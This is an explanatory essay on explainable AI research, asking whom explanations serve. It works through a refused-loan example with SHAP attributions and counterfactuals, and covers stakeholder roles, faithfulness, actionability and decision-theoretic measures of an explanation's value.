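# Who machine learning explanations are for: choosing the intended user of interpretability research

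## Kinds of explanation and the people who might use them

A machine learning model turns inputs into an output, such as a credit score, a diagnosis or a paragraph of text, using numbers set during training. Large models hold billions of these numbers, and people learn little from reading them directly. Interpretability research, much of it called explainable AI or XAI, tries to make such models understandable. It produces explanations, which are information about why a model gave an output or how the model works, for someone to read or use. Papers in the field often don't specify who that someone is. An engineer looking for a fault and a person turned down by a bank may both ask for an explanation of the same model, and there is no obvious reason why one explanation should suit both.

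The question "explainable to whom?" is older than modern machine learning. Preece, Harborne and colleagues (2018), in *Stakeholders in Explainable AI*, trace it to the expert systems of the late 1970s and early 1980s, which applied rules to imitate specialists. One rule from the medical system MYCIN, reprinted in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017), is roughly that if an organism is gram-negative and has the shape of a coccus, there is strongly suggestive evidence that it is Neisseria. Such a program could print the chain of rules behind its conclusion. Developers wanted the printout for testing, and end users needed some grounds for trust. But according to Preece and colleagues, developers often found the traces too complex, and doctors and other specialists did not recognise the reasoning as anything like their own. Engineers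 began to rebuild the rule bases so that the steps would look more familiar, but by then the expert-systems boom was nearly over and the work saw little uptake.

### One refused loan, two explanations

An invented lender is enough to show how far two explanations of one decision can differ. It scores each applicant by the formula

score = 0.4 × income in thousands + 3 × years at address − 5 × late payments

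and approves anyone who reaches 20. One applicant earns 40 thousand a year, has lived at her address for 2 years and has paid late once. Her score is 16 + 6 − 5 = 17, so the lender refuses. The average applicant earns 45 thousand, has 5 years at the address and no late payments, and scores 33.

A feature attribution lists how much each input, or "feature", contributed to one output. Two methods are common. LIME fits a simple linear model to the original model's behaviour close to one particular case. SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee introduced in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017), starts from the model's average output and measures how far the expected output moves as each input becomes known, averaging over every possible order. For a linear formula with independent inputs, each input's SHAP value is weight × (applicant's value − average value).

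| Input | Weight | Applicant | Average applicant | Attribution | Value that would bring approval by itself |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income (thousands) | 0.4 | 40 | 45 | −2 | 47.5 |
| Years at address | 3 | 2 | 5 | −9 | 3 |
| Late payments | −5 | 1 | 0 | −5 | 0 |

The attributions add up to −16, the gap between 17 and 33. More than half of that gap comes from years at the address, and a developer who sees this pattern across many refusals can learn what the model relies on. The developer might then check whether length of residence predicts repayment, or whether using it mostly lowers renters' scores.

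The list is much less useful to the applicant. It doesn't show that she is 3 points short, because it compares her with the average applicant instead of the cutoff. If she took it as advice and raised her income to the average of 45 thousand, the −2 would disappear, but her score would be only 19 and the lender would still refuse her. The numbers also depend on the choice of baseline. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022) describes another common baseline, in which every input is zero. Against that baseline, her score of 17 splits into +16, +6 and −5, and the late payment becomes the only factor that lowers her score.

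She needs a counterfactual explanation, a statement of what would have to change in the input for the output to change. An income of 47.5 thousand would change the output, and so would one more year at the address. A clean payment record would raise her score to 22, but the late payment has already happened, and she cannot speed up the extra year. If she needs the money now, income may be the only thing she can change, although the attribution ranks it last.

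*Counterfactual Explanations and Algorithmic Recourses for Machine Learning* (2020) makes the same distinction using a refused mortgage applicant, who wonders why the bank said no and what she could do differently. "CreditScore was too low" answers only the first question. Wachter and colleagues say a counterfactual should help a person "act rather than merely understand". Their method searches for the input closest to the applicant's own that yields the desired output. To compare changes in different units, such as income and years, they divide each change by how widely that input typically varies (its median absolute deviation). Suppose the applicant would get the loan with either 7.5 thousand more in income or one more year at her address, and the deviations are 15 thousand and 4 years. The income change counts as 0.5 and the extra year as 0.25, so the search returns the extra year, which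 doesn't help somebody who needs a loan this month. Wachter and colleagues recommend offering several counterfactuals, partly because the person may be unable to make the nearest change.

Real lending data suggest that the invented case is not unusual. Cheon, Friedler and Ustun (2024), in *Feature Responsiveness Scores*, trained models on three public credit data sets and, for each person a model refused, listed the four inputs with the highest SHAP or LIME scores. They then checked whether a feasible change to any one of the four would have brought approval. For a logistic regression on home-equity credit data covering 5,842 people, 77.3% of the SHAP lists and 92.7% of the LIME lists contained no such input. This is partly because the model gave 22.2% of the people refused no route to approval and required another 36.8% to change two or more inputs together. The remaining 41.0% could have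 been approved by changing one input, but only 22.7% of all the SHAP lists included an input that would work. So about 45% of the people who could have been approved by changing one input got a SHAP list without one that would work.

Counterfactuals can also mislead. By definition, they hold every other input constant, but in people's lives other inputs change too. If the applicant moves house to take a job that pays 47.5 thousand, her years at the address drop to 0 and her score to 14, worse than before. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2026) point out in *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* that an applicant would naturally assume that overshooting the target does no harm, and that the advice still holds after modest changes elsewhere, such as growing two years older while saving. Overshooting is safe in the loan formula but may not be in more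 complicated models, and the applicant can't tell which kind she faces. Cheon and colleagues found a person whom their model would approve if credit use fell from 99% to 66% of the available limit, but not if it fell to 55%.

Attributions are also less reliable for complicated models. Günther and colleagues show that SHAP values track a model's behaviour exactly only when the model is additive, meaning that it is a sum of separate terms with one input each, like the loan score. In their heart-disease example, the SHAP values for age appeared to rise with age among similar patients, but when they raised one patient's age and changed nothing else, the predicted risk fell.

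### Readable models and the insides of networks

LIME, SHAP and counterfactuals are post-hoc explanations, which people compute after training a model. The alternative is to build a model that people can read, such as the loan score. Anyone who has the formula can work out the score's attributions, counterfactuals and much else by hand.

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, wants courts, hospitals and lenders to use interpretable models and stop trying to explain opaque ones. Her main example is COMPAS, a proprietary tool that American courts use to predict re-arrest. It takes more than 130 inputs, and she reports that three rules about age and past crimes predict equally well. She had not yet found a high-stakes problem that required a black box, though she allows that some may exist. But whether a model is readable depends on the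 reader. Sokol and Flach (2021), in *Explainability Is in the Mind of the Beholder*, argue that people can understand a small decision tree only if they know how to follow one, and cite evidence that lay people wrongly assume the question at the top of the tree is the most important.

Nobody has a set of three rules that can stand in for a large language model. Mechanistic interpretability is the study of the internal computations of neural networks, and one of its main tools is the sparse autoencoder (SAE). *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) describes SAEs plainly. At any layer, the network's state is a long list of numbers called an activation, in which many concepts overlap. An SAE learns a large dictionary of directions and rebuilds each activation from just a few of them. Researchers also call these directions "features", a confusing reuse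 of the word, and hope that each stands for one concept. Training rewards only accurate rebuilding, and the labels come later, when a person or another model reads the texts that activate a direction most strongly and writes down what they share.

A feature's label is a guess until someone tests it. Šekrst and Geld treat a test by Lindsey and colleagues as the best available standard. Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude Haiku 3.5, a language model from Anthropic, for the capital of the state that contains Dallas, and a "Texas" feature became active before the model answered "Austin". When they suppressed that feature and put a "California" feature in its place, the model answered "Sacramento". The features came from a second network, related to the SAE, that imitates the original with readable parts. The test is persuasive, but it took a lot of human work for a single prompt.

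A newer tool, the natural language autoencoder, uses two copies of the model instead of a dictionary. One copy describes an activation in English, and the other tries to rebuild the activation from that description. For three Claude models, the rebuilt activations capture roughly 60 to 80% of the variation in the originals. Šekrst and Geld object that a description can contain enough information to identify an activation and still be wrong about what the activation does.

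### Faithfulness

Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects what the model does, and plausibility is how convincing people find it. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, complain that researchers conflate the two. They worry that a judge could receive a convincing but unfaithful explanation of a re-arrest prediction and take it for the model's reasoning. Rudin gives an example of how this could happen. A model may use age and criminal history but not race. Because all three are correlated in the data, a second model that does use race can reproduce most of the first model's predictions. The "explanation" would then be that the defendant is likely to be arrested because he is black, which misdescribes how the first model made its prediction.

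Rudin concludes that a post-hoc explanation can never be perfectly faithful, because a perfect copy would be the model itself. Jacovi and Goldberg agree that approximations lose information, but they treat faithfulness as a matter of degree and would rather establish when an explanation is faithful enough for a given model, task or range of inputs. Their position seems more workable when explanations have different users. Rudin's argument applies to explanations that are themselves approximate models. A statement such as "An income of 47.5 thousand would have been enough" leaves out nearly everything about the lender's formula, but it is exactly true of it.

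Faithfulness is easy to check in the loan example. Replacing the applicant's 2 years at the address with the average of 5 raises the score by 9, just as the attribution implies. In a large network, nobody can observe the reasoning directly, so researchers use proxies, such as deleting the words that an explanation marks as important to see whether the output changes. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes that these proxies rest on different assumptions and may capture different aspects of faithfulness.

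An explanation's usefulness to its user is not a valid proxy for its faithfulness. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users find the punctuation unconvincing, reject those answers and make better decisions, although the highlights have nothing to do with how the model reached its output. An experiment on users' decisions can therefore show that an explanation is useful without showing whether it is faithful.

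### Six roles around the same loan

Tomsett, Braines and colleagues (2018) argue in *Interpretable to Whom?* that it makes little sense to ask whether a system is interpretable without specifying to whom. They distinguish six roles that people can have in relation to a machine learning system, and one of their scenarios is a loan application.

| Role | Who holds it in the loan case | Goal |
|---|---|---|
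| Creators | The lender's developers, or an outside firm | Improve the system, for example its accuracy or its fairness |
| Operators | Staff who deal with customers | Enter the right data and pass on useful information |
| Executors | Senior staff who set the rule for approval | Make good lending decisions |
| Decision-subjects | The applicant | Learn why, and challenge or change the outcome |
| Data-subjects | Earlier applicants whose records trained the model | Protect their privacy and know how their data affect other people |
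| Examiners | Financial regulators, the ombudsman | Check past decisions and compliance with the rules |

The people in these rows need different kinds of explanation. Attributions suit creators, and Tomsett and colleagues suggest LIME for operators as well. The applicant wants a counterfactual. An examiner may want to run dozens of what-if cases and needs the system to respond as it did on the day of the original decision, which is difficult if the lender keeps retraining the model. Earlier applicants never see an output, so an explanation of a single decision doesn't help them. They need to know how the system works and what it does with their records.

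Goals can also conflict. The lender may worry that an applicant who understands the score too well will game it, since a letter naming 47.5 thousand as the passing income gives applicants a reason to overstate their income. The law determines what lenders must disclose regardless of this worry.

One person can hold several roles at once. Somebody who plans a drive with a phone app is its operator, its executor and its decision-subject. For medical advice, Tomsett and colleagues could not agree whether the executor is the doctor, who bears responsibility for the treatment, or the patient, who ultimately agrees to it. Later lists divide the roles differently. *Beyond Technocratic XAI* (2025) lists developers, validators, operators and subjects, and other schemes describe users by what they know as well as by what they do. *GFGE* (2026) uses three roles: the developer, the domain expert (a professional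 such as a doctor or fraud analyst who uses a model's output but did not build the model) and the affected person (the subject of a decision that the output helps to make). Any of them could be an explanation's intended user, the person it is built to help.

Preece and colleagues, largely the same team that proposed the six roles, sorted the people with a stake in explainable AI into developers, theorists, ethicists and users. They judged that the first three groups produced the vast majority of the literature. Three of the six roles, operators, executors and decision-subjects, belong to the users group.

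## The case for choosing the user and the decision first

An explanation answers a why-question, and people who ask why usually leave part of the question unsaid. Suppose the refused loan applicant asks, "Why did you turn me down?" She may be thinking of her neighbour, who also earns 40 thousand and has also paid late once, but got the loan. The neighbour has 3 years at the address, one more than she has, and scores exactly 20, so the answer is the missing year. Or she may be thinking of a colleague with the same income and the same 2 years at his address, who has never paid late and got the loan with a score of 22. Then the answer is her late payment. Both answers are true of the same decision, but neither answers the other question, since the neighbour also paid late and the colleague has been at his address no longer than she has at hers.

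### Why this and not that

*The Pragmatic Theory of Explanation* (van Fraassen, 1980) bases its account of explanation on questions like hers. AcaWiki's summary lists three parts of a why-question. The topic is the fact to be explained, here the refusal. The contrast class is the alternatives the asker has in mind. The relevance relation determines what sort of fact would count as an answer, and it can differ even when two people share a topic and a contrast class. The applicant and the lender's developer may both ask why the formula refused her instead of approving her, but she wants to find something she can change, while the developer wants to know why years at the address carry so much weight.

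Van Fraassen illustrates the point with a short story. A guest asks his host why a tower on the estate must cast such a long shadow over the terrace. The textbook answer is the tower's height and the angle of the sun. The host instead says that he built the tower in 1930 and made it 175 feet high, one foot for each year since Marie Antoinette's birth. A maid later tells the guest that the host wanted the shadow to reach, at every sunset, the terrace where he had once declared his love. In her version, the length of the shadow explains the height of the tower, which reverses the textbook order because the question is now about the builder's reasons.

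A why-question also assumes that its topic is true, that the alternatives are false, and that there is a relevant answer. If the applicant asks why the lender refused her and not a man with the same income, address history and payment record, the lender should correct her, because the formula would have refused him too. Cani (2016), in *The Pragmatics of explanation*, treats the rejection of such questions and the asymmetry between tower and shadow as two traditional problems that van Fraassen tried to solve by appeal to context.

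Tim Miller, a computer scientist, urged explainable AI researchers to adopt the idea in a 2019 review of philosophy, psychology and cognitive science. He argued that people usually want to know why P happened instead of Q, and that they often leave the listener to guess Q.

A feature attribution answers a specific question, even if nobody chose that question carefully. Suppose a model gives an applicant a score of 17. SHAP explains why she scored 17 and not 33 if the baseline is the average applicant, or why she scored 17 and not 0 if the baseline is zero, though she asked neither question. Calling SHAP a good explanation method is therefore incomplete without saying which question it answers well and for whom. The claim is too vague to check until someone specifies who is asking and for what purpose.

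Not all philosophers accept that what counts as an explanation depends on who is asking. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *20th Century Theories of Scientific Explanation* covers several rivals to pragmatic theories, including causal accounts and accounts that treat explanation as unification. Carl Hempel, whose model set the terms of the debate, wanted a concept of explanation as independent of the asker as mathematical proof is. In 1987 Philip Kitcher and Wesley Salmon objected that van Fraassen puts so few limits on relevance that almost anything could explain almost anything. If they are right, his theory would let a lender count any true statement that satisfied an applicant as an explanation.

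For machine learning models, faithfulness supplies much of the missing limit. Whether one more year at the address would have brought approval is a fact about the formula, the same for everyone, and Hempel's ideal fits it well. The asker matters when somebody chooses which of the many facts about the formula to report. Researchers need to know who will read a statement to check whether it is useful, but not to check whether it is true of the model, so the argument leaves room for a good deal of research with no user in view.

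### Judging research by what people can do with it

In *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026) focus on the user because they think interpretability has become a large field with few practical effects. They partly blame how researchers judge each other's work. A paper can be accepted for a new method without showing that anyone could do anything with it. Even at a 2025 workshop on actionable interpretability, 21.8% of submissions had at least one reviewer who called them insufficiently actionable.

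Under their definition, work is actionable if it produces insights about a model that "inform or guide actions toward non-interpretability objectives". An action is a decision that people would not have made without the insight. Using one interpretability result to produce another doesn't count. An attribution that points to years at the address also doesn't count if the lender's lawyers had already told the developers to drop that input.

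Actionability varies along two dimensions, concreteness and validation. Concreteness is how specific the action is. "This could make lending fairer" is vague, whereas "drop years at the address and lower the cutoff until the number of approvals is the same as before" is concrete. Validation is how much evidence there is that the action helps. For the lender, that evidence might be a comparison of defaults and renters' approval rates before and after the change.

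Orgad and colleagues place existing work on this map. Some researchers have proposed checking scientific models by explaining them, so that scientists know when to trust a prediction. These proposals are concrete but untested, so they rank low on validation. Methods for editing what a language model has stored rank high on both dimensions. These methods build on a 2021 paper by Geva and colleagues, which proposed that certain layers of a language model work like a memory, in which patterns act as keys that call up stored values. That paper ranks low on both dimensions because it recommended no particular action to anyone. Other researchers then used the idea to change what a model had stored without fully retraining it, and showed that the edits worked.

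Who acts also matters, and Orgad and colleagues distinguish five audiences.

| Audience | Example of an action | Output that would help |
|---|---|---|
| AI developers and researchers | Curate training data; remove or strengthen a behaviour | Analysis of individual data points; methods for changing behaviour |
| Deployment engineers | Debug failures in one application | Explanations of the model's errors |
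| Domain experts and practitioners | Check the model's reasoning; refine how they work | Explanations in terms of the domain's own features |
| End users | Trust or override an output; adjust behaviour | A broad reason in everyday terms; controls for steering the model |
| Policymakers and auditors | Enforce compliance or transparency | Summaries of the whole system |

Orgad and colleagues expect interpretability work to become more actionable if researchers name its audience and the decisions it should support, and supply the code or instructions that audience would need. The refused loan applicant doesn't fit well in any row. "End users" is closest, but she can't override the lender's decision. Orgad and colleagues treat research on recourse as a neighbouring field, in which an "actionable" explanation helps a person get a different result next time. They widen the word to cover improvements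 to the model itself.

In their closing checklist, Orgad and colleagues ask researchers to name a specific problem, identify the audience, state what decisions or interventions the findings make possible, carry out the proposed action where they can, and work with large models and real data. They also ask researchers to judge success by standards from outside the field, and object to "grading on a curve", where researchers compare interpretability methods only with each other. A technique for changing a model's behaviour should beat simpler tools, such as rewording the prompt or training the model further, and leave the model's other abilities intact. An explanation should be useful to its audience, or at least translatable into a form that is.

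It is hard to say how much naming an audience would help. The evidence is a collection of successes, which Orgad and colleagues themselves call a small fraction of the literature, and it includes no comparison between projects that named an audience and projects that didn't. Model editing, one of the best successes, grew out of a paper that proposed no action for anyone to take.

### Methods before goals

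*Explainability Research Must Prioritize Foundations over Ad-hoc Methods* (Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues, 2026) argues that researchers developed methods before settling what the methods were for or how to tell whether they worked, and that the findings amount to little as a result. Rudin is one of its ten authors, and the paper repeats her preference for readable models where they are feasible, but it accepts that post-hoc methods are often the only tools available for large language models.

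*Explainability Research Must Focus on Foundations rather than Ad hoc Methods* (Srinivas, 2026) traces the project to a 2023 workshop on explainable AI in use, which several of the group's ten members helped to run. Researchers at the time commonly promised that their work would help with "high-stakes critical applications", but when the organisers asked for papers about real applications, they received surprisingly few. One described using explanations to improve the manufacture of solar cells. A survey of published papers and another of practitioners later gave the group stronger evidence for its impression that real applications were rare.

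Moshkovitz and colleagues sort the missing groundwork into four challenges: definitions, properties, evaluations and applications. Researchers have no agreed definition of an explanation, or even of a feature-based one, so the settings of their methods have no clear meaning. LIME users, for example, have to choose how large an area around the case being explained its simple model should fit, but it isn't clear what aspect of the explanation that choice should control.

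The properties an explanation needs depend on its use. A heat map over a mammogram may correctly highlight a lesion the radiologist already found, but give no information about the diagnosis or what to do next. Even if the map is perfectly faithful to the model, it is too incomplete for the radiologist's purpose.

The complaint about evaluation is that researchers optimise automatic scores without checking whether people work better with higher-scoring explanations. Moshkovitz and colleagues would keep automatic scores, which are easy to compute, but treat each one as a hypothesis to be tested. For example, stability would count in an explanation's favour only after someone had shown that it matters for the user's task.

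In applications, users differ in what they are allowed to change about a model. A developer who dislikes what an explanation reveals can alter the training data, but a domain expert who wants to impose a safety rule on the same model may have no authority to retrain it. An explanation designed without considering this difference can inform both users but give the expert no way to act on it.

The paper turns these challenges into five checks.

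| Check | What a paper should offer | Common failing |
|---|---|---|
| Clear definition | A precise aim, tied to a use and to the people involved | Circular or undefined goals |
| Falsifiable claims | A main claim that some experiment could refute | Axioms in place of evidence |
| Faithfulness | A test that matches the stated aim | A visualisation offered as validation |
| Application | A concrete real-world use | Vague claims such as "helps trust" |
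| Evaluation in context | A test with people in the intended setting, or a substitute measure that researchers have validated for the task | Synthetic metrics only |

Counterfactual explanations do well on the first check, because researchers can test whether a method has found "the smallest feasible change that would alter the output". "Human-understandable concepts" do badly, because few researchers who extract them from a model say precisely what a concept is. Moshkovitz and colleagues cite work that passes each check, but concede that perhaps no single paper passes all five. Srinivas is relaxed about this and admits that the group's own papers don't always comply, but is stricter about falsifiability, saying that researchers should consider removing claims that would be hard to refute.

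Moshkovitz and colleagues reply to three objections. Some researchers may think the field is too immature for foundations, since many current methods are broken and building theory around them would be a waste. They reply that the foundations they want are goals and tests for future methods, which don't require theorems about the present ones. Other researchers may prefer to develop new methods because these bring quick benefits, while foundations could take years. They reply that sound principles will save effort in the long run. That may be true, but the paper offers little support for this forecast.

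One objection is that explainability could develop the way deep learning did, where architectures and algorithms came first and the theory is still catching up. Moshkovitz and colleagues reply that deep learning had a clear signal of progress, since everyone could see predictions becoming more accurate on shared benchmarks. Explainability has no such signal, so they expect more methods to add to the confusion.

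This diagnosis seems right, but a missing signal is not quite the same as a missing user. Srinivas hopes for an equivalent of ImageNet, the image-classification contest that computer vision researchers accepted as their measure of progress. Such a contest would give hundreds of projects a target without requiring any of them to name a user. For tests with people, however, the joint paper advises against a single universal benchmark, because the task, the people and the criteria for success vary between domains.

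### How to describe a user

Suppose a researcher names "a nurse" as the intended user. In a hypothetical hospital, a model estimates each patient's risk of getting seriously worse overnight, and the ward's rule is to call the doctor when the risk reaches 20%. At 3 a.m. the model puts one patient at 30%. The nurse on duty studied statistics before nursing.

Her role is that of an operator or an executor, because she enters the readings and acts on the result. *Beyond Technocratic XAI* describes operators as having high domain knowledge and low technical knowledge, and lists counterfactuals among the methods that suit them, though it also warns against sorting people by job title. This description may fit most of her colleagues. If they learned that a normal breathing rate would bring the estimate under 20%, they could measure the breathing rate again.

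She could do that too, but she could also use a record of how past estimates turned out. Suppose that of every 100 patients the model put near 30%, only 12 got seriously worse. The model may overestimate risk, in which case this patient's risk may be below the ward's threshold. Or nurses may have called the doctor in time to keep other patients from getting worse. With her training, she would consider that possibility before relying on the number. Someone designing for "a nurse" in general would probably not have shown her the record.

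*Beyond Expertise and Roles* (Suresh, Gomez and colleagues, 2021) separates what people know from what they need. Knowledge can be formal (from textbooks and courses), instrumental (from using tools) or personal (from experience). Each type can concern machine learning, the domain that the data come from, or the "milieu" (the surroundings and society in which someone encounters the system). The nurse has formal knowledge of medicine, and some of machine learning through statistics. She knows monitors and paper warning charts well but has never used a machine learning toolkit. From experience, she remembers patients who looked fine on the monitor and collapsed an hour later, and she knows how long a doctor takes to reach the ward at night.

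Needs come in three levels. The long-term goals are to understand the model and to build trust in it. Below them are seven objectives, such as debugging a model or contesting a decision, and below those are five tasks that a person can carry out directly. On the night shift, the nurse's objective is to decide what to do with the output, and her task is to judge whether one prediction is reliable. When the doctor arrives and asks why she called, she has to justify an action, so she needs to know what information the model used. A month later she joins a committee that wants to improve the tool, and she needs to know its general strengths and weaknesses. Her job title and knowledge have stayed the same, but she has needed three different explanations.

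Suresh and colleagues tested their vocabulary on 58 papers, excluding any that presented a technique without discussing its users. With a few exceptions, the vocabulary could describe the people and needs in those papers. One exception was persuasion, which they left out because it is a need that the company deploying a system imposes on the person reading the explanation. The results show that the vocabulary covers what researchers say about users, but it remains open whether designers who adopt it produce better explanations.

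An interview study gives some independent support for doubting that people in the same broad group need the same explanations. Hoffman, Mueller and colleagues (2023), in *Explainable AI*, interviewed 18 professionals who had developed or used AI or autonomous systems, all but two of whom had worked in more than one role. They concluded that different groups need different kinds of explanation "only to a limited extent", since people in one group can have different responsibilities and one person's responsibilities change. Only about half of the interviewees said they always wanted explanations or needed better ones than they had. The sample was small, and everyone in it had a postgraduate degree and experience with such systems, so the result may not apply to patients or loan applicants.

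Another option is to describe users by what they want from the system. *What Do We Want From Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)?* (Langer, Oster and colleagues, 2021) lists 29 of these wants, or "desiderata", drawn from more than 100 publications. They include fairness, usability and legal compliance. The paper groups the people who hold them into five classes: users, developers, affected parties, deployers and regulators. The matching of wants to classes is partly guesswork, because Langer and colleagues relied mostly on common sense where a publication named no class. Most of the publications also merely assert that explanations would help.

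Their account of how an explanation satisfies a want is more useful than the list. A method supplies information, the information improves someone's understanding, and that understanding helps satisfy the want. Any of these steps can fail. For example, the nurse might have the right information at 3 a.m. but no time to take it in.

Langer and colleagues also distinguish "epistemic" satisfaction, being able to tell whether a system has some property, from "substantial" satisfaction, the system actually having it. The record of past estimates may show the nurse that the model exaggerates, but somebody else will have to fix the model. The two kinds of satisfaction can even move in opposite directions. The record helps the nurse judge how far to trust the model, and she will probably trust it less. The hospital manager who bought the tool and wanted staff to accept it might count the same explanation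 as a failure. So to judge whether the explanation succeeded, we need to know what it was for as well as what the nurse knows.

### Before the research or before the claim

These points concern how to judge an explanation, and they don't show that researchers must choose a user before they begin. Seven years after SHAP was invented, Cheon and colleagues tested whether SHAP lists show refused borrowers a way to get approved. They named the user when they ran the test, and they got a clear answer without SHAP's inventors needing to have had those borrowers in mind.

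Neither of the 2026 position papers claims more than this, even if their titles suggest more. Moshkovitz and colleagues mainly criticise methods that are supposed to help stakeholders, and exempt research that studies the insides of models for scientific understanding. They describe the order of their four challenges as a logical dependency, but accept that researchers may start with any of them. Orgad and colleagues say that exploratory work need not lead to action at once, and that they do not disagree with David Bau's defence of curiosity-driven research. Langer and colleagues say that a team can start from what people want and look for a method, or start from a method and check whether it meets anyone's wants.

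There are still practical reasons to choose early. Many methods have settings that a team can choose only once it knows the question, such as SHAP's baseline, or how to weigh a year at an address against a thousand in income when searching for the nearest counterfactual. Changing a baseline is easy, so a team loses little by waiting until it has a user. Retraining a large sparse autoencoder is much more work, so a choice made with no particular user in mind could be hard to undo. But a team that designs everything around the night nurse may overlook a finding that would have helped the model's developers. Which risk is greater will vary from project to project.

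Researchers have a stronger reason to choose the user before testing a method than before starting the research. Suppose a team tries its finished method on each of the five audiences that Orgad and colleagues list, then announces that the intended user was whichever group did best. If the method helps nobody, and each trial has an independent 5% chance of showing a benefit by luck, the chance that at least one audience appears to benefit is 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23%. The team could avoid this by naming the user, the decision and the measure of success before the trials, or by running a fresh trial on the group that did best. Neither requires knowing who the user will be when the research begins.

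## Measuring an explanation by the decision it improves

Someone who has named a user and a decision still needs to know how much an explanation improved that decision, and how much any explanation could have improved it. Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025) address both questions in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, using statistical decision theory, the mathematics of choosing under uncertainty. They treat an explanation as information and value it by how much it raises the average score of someone's decisions. They presented a revised version in 2026 at ICML, a large machine learning conference.

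The framework grew partly out of frustration with user studies. Jessica Hullman (2024) complained in *minimum criteria for studies evaluating human decision making* that many experiments ranking explanation methods aren't very informative because they define the decision too loosely. If participants do no better with an explanation, the explanation may be poor, or the task may have left no room for improvement.

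### A decision about a biopsy

A decision task consists of possible states of the world, possible actions, a score for each action in each state (the "utility"), and a prior, which is the probability of each state before anyone looks at the case at hand. In an invented example with the same form as one that Guo and colleagues use, a doctor must decide whether to order a biopsy for a disease that is either present or absent. A biopsy scores 1 if the disease is present and 0 if it is absent, and waiting scores 0.5 either way. Of the doctor's patients, 30% have a risk of 0.9 and 70% have a risk of 0.1, so the prior probability of disease is 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.34.

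Before choosing, the doctor sees the patient's scan and records, a model's prediction, and perhaps an explanation of that prediction. To work out what these signals are worth, researchers also need to estimate, from past cases, how often each combination of signals and states occurs.

The *baseline* is the best average score that anyone could get without looking at individual patients. Ordering a biopsy for everyone would score 0.34 and waiting for everyone would score 0.50, so the baseline is 0.50. The *benchmark* is the average score of an ideal reasoner, who sees each patient's inputs, knows exactly how often patients with such inputs have the disease, and always takes the action with the highest expected score. The ideal reasoner orders a biopsy for high-risk patients (0.9, against 0.5 for waiting) and waits for low-risk ones (0.5, against 0.1 for a biopsy). The average is 0.3 × 0.9 +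 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.62. Out of every 100 patients, the ideal reasoner still gives 3 an unnecessary biopsy and sends 7 home with the disease.

In symbols, where u(a, s) is the score of action a in state s, X stands for the inputs and E for an average:

baseline R(∅) = max over a of E[u(a, s)]

benchmark R(X) = E[ max over a of E[u(a, s) | X] ]

theoretic value of explanation = R(X) − R(∅) = 0.62 − 0.50 = 0.12

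The last formula has no term for the explanation, so the theoretic value depends only on the decision problem and is the same for SHAP, a counterfactual or any other method. Guo and colleagues consider this an advantage because researchers can calculate the value before recruiting participants. If it is small compared with the baseline, even a perfect decision-maker gains little from looking closely at individual patients, and the task is poorly suited to testing explanations.

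### Why an ideal reasoner gains nothing from an explanation

It may seem odd that the benchmark leaves the explanation out. Suppose the ideal reasoner already has a patient's inputs x and the model's prediction ŷ, and then receives a SHAP list z. The list comes from a fixed calculation on x and ŷ. Two patients with the same x and ŷ get the same list even if only one of them has the disease, so the list can't help to tell them apart:

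P(disease | x, ŷ, z) = P(disease | x, ŷ)

The reasoner's probabilities don't change, so the best action and the average score don't change either. If the reasoner has everything the model used, the model's prediction is redundant for the same reason. Guo and colleagues prove the result with a 1953 theorem by David Blackwell, which implies that processing a signal can never make it more useful to an ideal decision-maker. Economists call the processed signal a "garbling" of the original, even when most people would find it clearer.

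Anyone who offers people such an explanation therefore assumes that they fall short of the ideal reasoner. Guo and colleagues call this assuming "irrationality". The term sounds harsher than it is, because the ideal reasoner knows the exact disease rate for every pattern of inputs, and no doctor does. Even a sensible doctor could learn something from a model trained on a million patients she has never met.

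Guo and colleagues describe several ways people can fall short of the best decision. Some perceive the inputs imprecisely, and may find a SHAP list easier to connect with the disease than a whole scan. Others understand the risks but sometimes choose badly, perhaps because they are short of time. They might judge whether the model is likely to be right about a patient by comparing the inputs an explanation highlights with their own understanding of the disease.

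Someone who doesn't know how the inputs or the predictions relate to the disease can't make that comparison. An explanation can help this person only if it includes information about the state itself, such as the probability that the prediction is correct. A counterfactual similarly helps the refused loan applicant, who doesn't know enough about the lender's formula to check a SHAP list against it.

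Blackwell's theorem doesn't apply when an explanation contains facts that its user lacks. In *Effective Explanations Support Planning Under Uncertainty* (2026), participants found their way across maps that they could see only in part, so even an ideal reasoner could have benefited from being told what the hidden part contained. Getting an explanation shortened their paths by 7.73 units on average (95% interval 6.12 to 9.05). The researchers scored the explanations in advance by how much they should help a partly informed listener, and each step up from bad to medium to good shortened the path by another 3.65 units (3.00 to 4.25).

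### How much a particular person could gain, and does

The theoretic value of 0.12 is the gain over ignoring the patients' differences, and few doctors do that. Suppose that without an explanation, this doctor biopsies two thirds of her high-risk patients and one seventh of her low-risk ones. Out of every 100 patients, she biopsies 20 high-risk patients, with an average score of 0.9, and 10 low-risk patients, with an average score of 0.1, and waits on the other 70. Her overall average is 0.54, which leaves 0.08 to gain.

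Guo and colleagues define this remaining gain, the *human-complementary value*, in terms of the information in a person's decisions. If H stands for what the doctor decided without the explanation, the value is

R(X and H) − R(H)

R(H) is the score of an ideal reasoner who sees only the doctor's decisions. She sends 30 patients for a biopsy, and 19 of them have the disease. Of the 70 she doesn't send, 15 have it. The reasoner can do no better than copy her decisions, so it scores 0.54. If it also sees the inputs, it scores 0.62, which is 0.08 higher.

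An earlier version of the paper includes a worked example about house prices. Knowing a house's year of construction, number of bedrooms and building material cut the ideal reasoner's average error by 24.2 percentage points (95% interval 22.4 to 26.1). When the reasoner already had people's price estimates, the same facts cut the error by only 9 points (8.1 to 9.9), evidently because people had already taken most of the information into account.

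A doctor may notice things about a patient that the data don't contain, and then R(X) is no longer a ceiling on what she can achieve. Using decisions in this way also helps with this problem, because H will contain at least some of her private knowledge if that knowledge affects her decisions.

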